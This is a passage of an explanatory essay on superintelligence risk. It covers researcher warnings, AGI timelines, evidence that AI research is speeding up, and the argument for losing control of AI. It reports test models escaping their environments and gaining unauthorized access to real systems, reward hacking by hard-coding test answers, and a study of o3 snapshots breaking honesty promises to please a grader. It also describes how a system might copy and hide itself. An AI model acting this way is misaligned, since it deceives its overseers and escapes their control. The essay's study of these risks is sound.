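# Should the public and policymakers fear near-term superintelligence? Threat models and the case for cautious preparation

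## What the warnings of superintelligence claim

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that make the most capable AI models, think it could arrive within a few years and could kill everyone. Other experts think the prospect is remote, or that the fear distracts from harms already under way. The argument is decades old, but until 2026 mainly specialists discussed it.

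### The statements of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but pressed on because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The thread had more than 150 million views within two days.

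Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, then posted a longer account in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that concern increases with seniority. They continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first. Their methods can nudge a model toward better behavior but cannot reliably align it.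 Marks wrote that the plan, insofar as one exists, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors.

These warnings differ in their timing, probability and outcomes. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) opens with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade." Only Coxon used that date, and he gave no probability for it. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the ten years to 2036. Marks gave no probability, and his "similarly bad outcomes" cover more than extinction.

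Few people are better placed than Hubinger to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, since he works on alignment there. But the 10% figure in his post is a personal judgment about something that has never happened. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But Hinton has also told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

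None of the three said that today's systems are about to kill people. In a follow-up quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves AI. In its own risk report, published in August, Anthropic also rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations as "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this was an increase from "very low," and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

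Coxon did not claim to be exposing a cover-up. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a company in a race eventually has to cut corners. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no documents, no examples and nothing for the public to do. That is mostly fair, although Coxon's thread did mention one drastic measure, a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

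The warnings don't look much like marketing, although critics have long suspected AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Coxon had been at Anthropic only four months and left two months before any of his stock there would have vested, though he still holds a stake in OpenAI. A head of alignment who announces that his employer has no plan is also unlikely to be promoting it. Even a proven motive to exaggerate would only weaken the testimony and leave open whether the danger is real.

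Some people outside Anthropic went further than the three. Semafor quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." This contradicts VandeHei and Allen, who assured their readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

### What the words mean

Chess programs have been far better than every human player for about two decades, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in scientific research, programming, military planning and persuasion all at once.

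Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence: AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI could do most of the desk work of an accountant, a programmer or a paralegal. Definitions vary, however. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that people take. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists these and other definitions and faults most of them, some as inconsistent and others as impossible to meet. A forecast of AGI means little unless we know which definition the forecaster is using. When OpenAI unveiled its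 Astra model in 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived, while other people were still forecasting its date.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts examples from the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, which nobody had asked them to do. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

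Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Those break-ins were serious but did not reach that state, because both companies could still pause their evaluations and add monitoring, and they did. In an actual loss of control, a system might copy itself onto thousands of machines in a dozen countries, hide the copies, and keep working after its developer switched off the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, uses the term for cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, also counts cases in which people passively give control away.

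The Singapore document describes growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities needed to undermine human control, but concludes that current systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. That conclusion could soon be outdated, since models improve by the month. Bengio's group said the evidence does not yet allow a reliable answer to whether or how today's abilities would lead to loss of control.

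A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute used this threshold in the main forecasting study on the subject. With just over eight billion people alive, it means more than 800 million deaths. By the usual estimates, neither the Second World War nor the 1918 influenza killed close to that share, but a pandemic from an engineered virus might.

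An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. If AI systems came to run every army and every economy, and people lived comfortably but could never change that, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died. A plague that killed a billion people and left the survivors to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Loss of control over AI can lead to either kind of catastrophe, or to neither, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction. The slang term "p(doom)" means a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people who quote one are thinking only of extinction, while others include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so it is worth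 asking which they mean.

### Where the idea comes from

Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* explored the idea of machines overtaking people, and Alan Turing cited it when he wrote about machines taking control. The modern argument starts with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking wartime codes. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", in which progress is rapid because AI does the research that improves AI. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Hubinger's worry about self-improvement follows the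 same argument and adds a date.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined Good's condition. He argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could have almost any aim, including a pointless one such as making paper clips. But almost any aim would give the system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. On this account, a superintelligence without malice could still be dangerous to people if they got its goal slightly wrong.

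Industry leaders publicly endorsed the warnings in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, as did Hinton and Bengio. The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its brevity made the long list of signatories possible, but also meant that they did not commit themselves to any particular mechanism, date or policy.

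Two works of 2025 filled those gaps. "AI 2027," by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is an almost month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows soon after. It ends either with the AI wiping out humanity or with the developers slowing down in time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for a worldwide halt. Little in Coxon's thread was new, but the size of its audience was, and so was the public agreement of a serving head of alignment.

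### Four questions in one

Arguments about these warnings tend to conflate four questions: whether superintelligence can arrive soon, whether it would be dangerous, whether anyone can do anything useful about it, and whether people should be afraid. Answering one does not settle the others, and much of the heated debate in September came from people who were answering different questions. Hubinger was talking mainly about danger, while Forlini, who called the matter incredibly serious, was asking what anyone should do.

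Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, shows how the answers can differ. He answers no to the first question in the title of his *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Yet he calls the conduct behind the Hugging Face break-in negligent, which implies that the company could have acted otherwise, and he regards attacks like it as the harm people should fear: "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." A legislator who agreed with him could still vote for stricter rules on how companies test their models. Christiano would want rules too, but for another reason. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless development slows.

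"AI could kill everyone" describes an outcome but not how it would come about. A threat model is a stated chain of steps that could lead to a harm, each of which someone can check. Four threat models cover most of what people worry about. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. The second is deliberate misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or crippling a power grid. The third is a seizure of power or a war, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state, or competition over AI pushes great powers into fighting. The fourth is the gradual erosion of human influence, in which people hand one decision after another to AI systems, with no single step that looks alarming, until they cannot take the decisions back.

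The September statements were mostly about loss of control, the route that many listeners find hardest to believe. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that this focus has misled people, who find a rogue AI implausible and conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the deeper danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then make terrible weapons. Whether or not he is right about which danger is deeper, the conclusion he criticizes does not follow, because three of the four routes do not require a machine to turn on its makers.

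The word "fear" has two senses. An engineer who says "I fear the bridge won't hold" can be calmly stating a belief about danger. That belief is more or less probable, and inspecting the bridge can change it. Fear can also be an emotion, the dread that keeps someone from driving across. People often have one without the other. Many nervous flyers know that the plane is safe, and many smokers aren't afraid even though they know the statistics.

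Much of the public took Hubinger's statement of belief as an expression of emotion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. Inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of planes. Their reading is not foolish, since 10% is a very high risk under either interpretation. But neither the public's fear nor the researchers' calm shows whether the estimate is right. Coxon wrote that senior people who sound measured in the press "express fear privately," but did not specify what kind of fear he meant.

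## Judging how soon superintelligence could arrive

No one can directly measure how far away superintelligence is, so a legislator who wants a date has to estimate one from four kinds of evidence. It helps to consider them roughly in order of how directly they rest on observation: what AI systems can measurably do today, how much AI already speeds up AI research (which Good's intelligence explosion depends on), mathematical models, and expert forecasts.

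All four ways of judging how soon superintelligence could arrive have limits. Capability tests cover only tasks that someone can score. AI companies hold the best data on research speed and decide what to publish. Forecasting models show which assumptions matter, but not whether they are true. Experts can consider factors that nobody can measure, but they can all make the same mistake. Most public debate starts with the last of these, with whichever expert forecast is in the news that week.

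### What AI can do now

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. For each model, METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and find the time at which it reaches 50%. Because the horizon measures human working time, a model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

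In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR needed harder tasks because the ones behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, as it explained in a February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026). Horizons used to double more slowly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

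If the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working month (167 hours) in a little over nine months, around September 2027. That growth takes 2.6 doublings. Reaching year-long tasks (about 2,000 working hours) would take 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, or about 22 months, which leads to the autumn of 2028.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the two dates above by only about four months. A change in pace would matter much more. If horizons went back to doubling every 210 days, they would reach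 the year-long task in mid-2030.

This evidence does not show when superintelligence will arrive. A system that succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a year would be astonishing, but it would not necessarily far outperform the best humans at nearly everything. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a simple rule, in which a model is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. Under that rule, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of just under nine hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%. Real models can do worse than the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), compared with the 44 minutes Ord's rule would give.

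The tasks are also unusually tidy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. METR has begun testing judgment too. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may be closing. But it had not closed by late 2026, when Epoch tried six leading models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met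 the standard Epoch expects of staff.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the difference by comparing horizons projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than on Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the projection was 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, so part of the gap may come from the projection. But even if the projection were five times too long, the horizon on real work would still be far shorter than the benchmark horizon.

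An exponential trend also doesn't have to continue. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That easier range doesn't explain the recent pace, since all the growth since March 2025 has been above it. But the finding does mean that nobody knows how hard it will be to go from 27 hours to 2,000. The trend could also become steeper if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

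### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on that. METR kept a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work.

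METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the same data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR measured improvement with an index of many benchmarks, so the estimate mostly reflects well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life."

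Outsiders can't check the central claim. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since rivals would want to know how to do AI research faster, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Congress could subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed and Mowshowitz (2026) endorses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

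Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could also have come from a change in training methods. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress shows no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, which could be the same improvement arriving later. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, about what one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up. METR agreed that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thought, for reasons that are redacted, that AI was now the main cause.

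OpenAI's data have the same ambiguity. The company published figures on how well 13 of its models predict code that was not in their training data, a basic test of pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary causes explain most of the acceleration. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power at once, so a similar jump would not happen every year.

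A controlled experiment would help to separate the causes, and METR has piloted one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and judged it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

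My reading of the evidence would be the wrong thing to legislate on here, but the direction is hard to miss.

Research at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up, partly because of AI. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether AI accounts for most of the speedup or a modest part of it.

### When progress feeds on itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. Better AI does more research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger. Economists compare the two effects using r, the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Efficiency here means how much useful AI work the same chips can do. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is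 below 1.

To see why, suppose efficiency has just doubled, so the same chips now do research twice as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 and 4.8 months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about four and a half years. If r = 0.75, the first five doublings take 12, 15, 19, 24 and 30 months, and the same thousandfold gain takes 35 years. With r fixed at 1.5, the model implies infinitely many doublings within five years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model can't be used to predict whether this would happen after a tenfold gain or a millionfold one.

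Limited compute can raise the threshold, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Suppose that labor and experiments matter equally, the supply of chips is fixed, and better AI improves only the labor. Doubling the labor then raises research effort by a factor of 1.4, the square root of 2, so r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. In the case with r = 1.5, progress now slows down, with successive doublings taking 12, 13.5 and 15 months.

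Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same reasoning in reverse, starting from METR's estimate. Part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which haven't sped up, so doubling the overall pace means better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments count equally, the research labor needed grows with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, to account for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Such self-reports deserve suspicion, since in a 2025 METR trial experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

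Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's study is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that r is high enough for an explosion afterward. A twofold speed-up without extra growth in compute counts against economists who expected scarce chips to block such a gain. Chips could still become the limit later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the objection. He concludes that the question of an explosion "could go either way." Even without one, he says, automation would make progress two to three times faster, which he thinks society could not handle.

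The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), he argues that the sustained acceleration Good imagined is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He gives three reasons to expect growth to slow: new ideas become harder to find, a process with many parts can move only as fast as its slowest part, and physical limits eventually apply. He also doubts that doubling hardware or software comes close to doubling intelligence, since exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement in chess and weather prediction.

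Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But transistor density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find and still leave r far above 1, so this objection can't rule out an explosion without an estimate of r. Thorstad's doubt about how much intelligence the doublings add is harder to answer, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

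### What forecasters expect

On November 10, 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that drew heavily on METR's study. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

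The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It includes scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the survey's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

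The 2050 figure is conditional, though people often quote it without the condition. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, and there is a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and moves the unconditional median to the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

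Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to master one field, while LEAP's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. But the forecasts also differ for similar systems. AI that automates all white-collar work is close to LEAP's AGI, and the AI Futures estimates for it are 35% to 65% before 2028, while the LEAP panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039.

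The dates of the two forecasts also matter. LEAP's panel answered six months before METR's study appeared, and the AI Futures forecasters changed their minds a great deal in less than three months. In August Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The newer forecast has better information, but it relies on one study whose key evidence is redacted. Cotra's and Davidson's revised views rely on the same study, so treating them all as separate confirmations would count METR's judgment several times.

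The remaining difference comes from assumptions, though the intelligence explosion matters less here than it seems to. Several of the AI Futures methods leave out the feedback loop and extend recent trends, and they still put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Adding the feedback loop to their full model moves the median earlier, to February 2027. These methods all assume that gains on measurable research tasks carry over to the whole job, including the judgment that AI lacked in METR's tests. A panelist who doubts this can accept every number in METR's chart and still answer 2050. Others accept rapid gains in capability but expect slow adoption to limit how quickly AI has effects, which is a separate question from when the technology will exist.

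### How past forecasts have done

"AI 2027" looked too fast within months of its publication. On its faster curve, AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's thread noted this in August 2025, when GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks at that success rate. Another commenter pointed out that scores on a standard programming test stood at 75%, while the scenario called for 85% by the end of the month. AI missed the four-hour mark, and the best measured figure was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

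The "AI 2027" scenario now looks too slow in its forecast of research speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The group's later model did worse. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. However, Lifland and colleagues wrote "AI 2027" themselves, and their favorable assessment of it rests on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

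The LEAP panel underestimated the pace of progress on the one question that events have already tested. Its median expert predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview model. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% during 2026.

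In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The confidence interval on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then.

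Forecasters have erred in both directions, but in 2026 they mostly underestimated how fast measurable skills would improve. That is a reason to expect AGI earlier than LEAP's panel did in the spring. It is a weaker reason to expect it in 2027, because none of these forecasts tested whether AI can do the unmeasured parts of a job. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed than most, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would reject any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

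## Testing the claim that humans could lose control of AI

Written out, the argument that people could lose control of AI has five premises:

1. Developers build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training gives some of those systems aims that nobody intended.
3. Most aims are easier to achieve with more power and without being switched off, so these systems act to gain power and to keep running.
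4. People fail to notice this, or fail to correct it in time.
5. The loss of control is permanent.

A critic can reject the conclusion by rejecting one premise, but has to say which one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. An AI that cheats on a programming test shows that training can go wrong, but not that people could not recover.

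*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* usefully separates an AI's ability to do something from its inclination to do it. Tests can measure whether an AI is able to copy itself to other machines, but it is harder to measure how often it would do so, and why.

### Whether developers will build systems with goals

For this argument, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions because they lead to some result, and tries other actions when those fail. Coding agents already meet this modest requirement, since they try a second repair when the first doesn't fix a bug.

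Developers build agents because customers will pay for work done without supervision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the growing use of increasingly autonomous agents for long tasks.

The premise also requires that AI can become much more capable than people. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) case, using the board game Go as its example. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so AI may not improve as quickly at running a company or a laboratory. But the premise requires only the weaker claim that AI can surpass human ability, which even prominent skeptics of the danger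 accept.

The best objection is that nobody needs a superintelligence with goals of its own. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could get the same benefits from many specialized AI services, each with a bounded task that ends when the work is done. Much of today's AI works this way, but a bounded task can be long. An agent that spends a month on one assignment has a goal that lasts a month, and developers are competing to offer longer assignments. Drexler described a safer way to build AI, but companies have no strong commercial reason to keep to it.

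### How training can teach a system to please its grader

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The grader is typically a program or another AI model, because people cannot score millions of attempts.

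Suppose a developer wants a model to write working code, and training rewards code that passes 20 tests. Working code passes, so the reward usually matches what the developer wants. But code that merely contains the 20 expected answers also passes, so training makes this trick, called reward hacking, more likely too.

Each trick works on only some tasks, but the more general habit of figuring out what the grader will check and supplying it works on nearly all of them. A model that knows a lot about how AI training works can learn this habit. The score can't reveal it, because a model trying to write working code and a model trying to get high marks score the same whenever the grader is right. When the grader is wrong, the model trying to get high marks scores higher, so training strengthens the habit.

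*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The two kinds of model behave alike in ordinary conditions, so the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behavior changed too.

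The researchers used snapshots from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then took the same test, in which they had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

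The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. In terms of odds, believing in a grader that rewards completion made a broken promise about twice as likely early in training and about 68 times as likely late in training. (The late calculation is 87/13 divided by 9/91.)

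The researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Here too, the grader's influence on the model grew during training. When they gave the model conflicting preferences from users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training. So training had increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than simply making the model more suggestible.

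These snapshots differ from the o3 released to the public, which had safety training. The results cover mainly coding tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that some quirk of the invented documents favored one side. Breaking a promise to finish some code is also far less serious than seizing power. The experiment is still strong evidence for the second premise, because an unintended aim grew stronger during training meant only to make the model more capable.

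The best objection is that developers can train better aims into a model, and Anthropic has evidence that they sometimes can. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior on a test built from fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test made them face the dilemmas themselves rather than give advice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

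This counts against the idea that training can only teach a model to pass the test it is given. But in the same study, training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test without improving results on separate audits. A model that aims to please its grader would produce the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training may teach such a model where a certain behavior earns marks without changing its goals. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly."

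Developers can therefore influence a model's aims but can't yet be confident of the result. This supports the modest form of the premise, that some systems will have unintended aims, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence's aims would be badly wrong.

### Whether a machine needs a survival instinct

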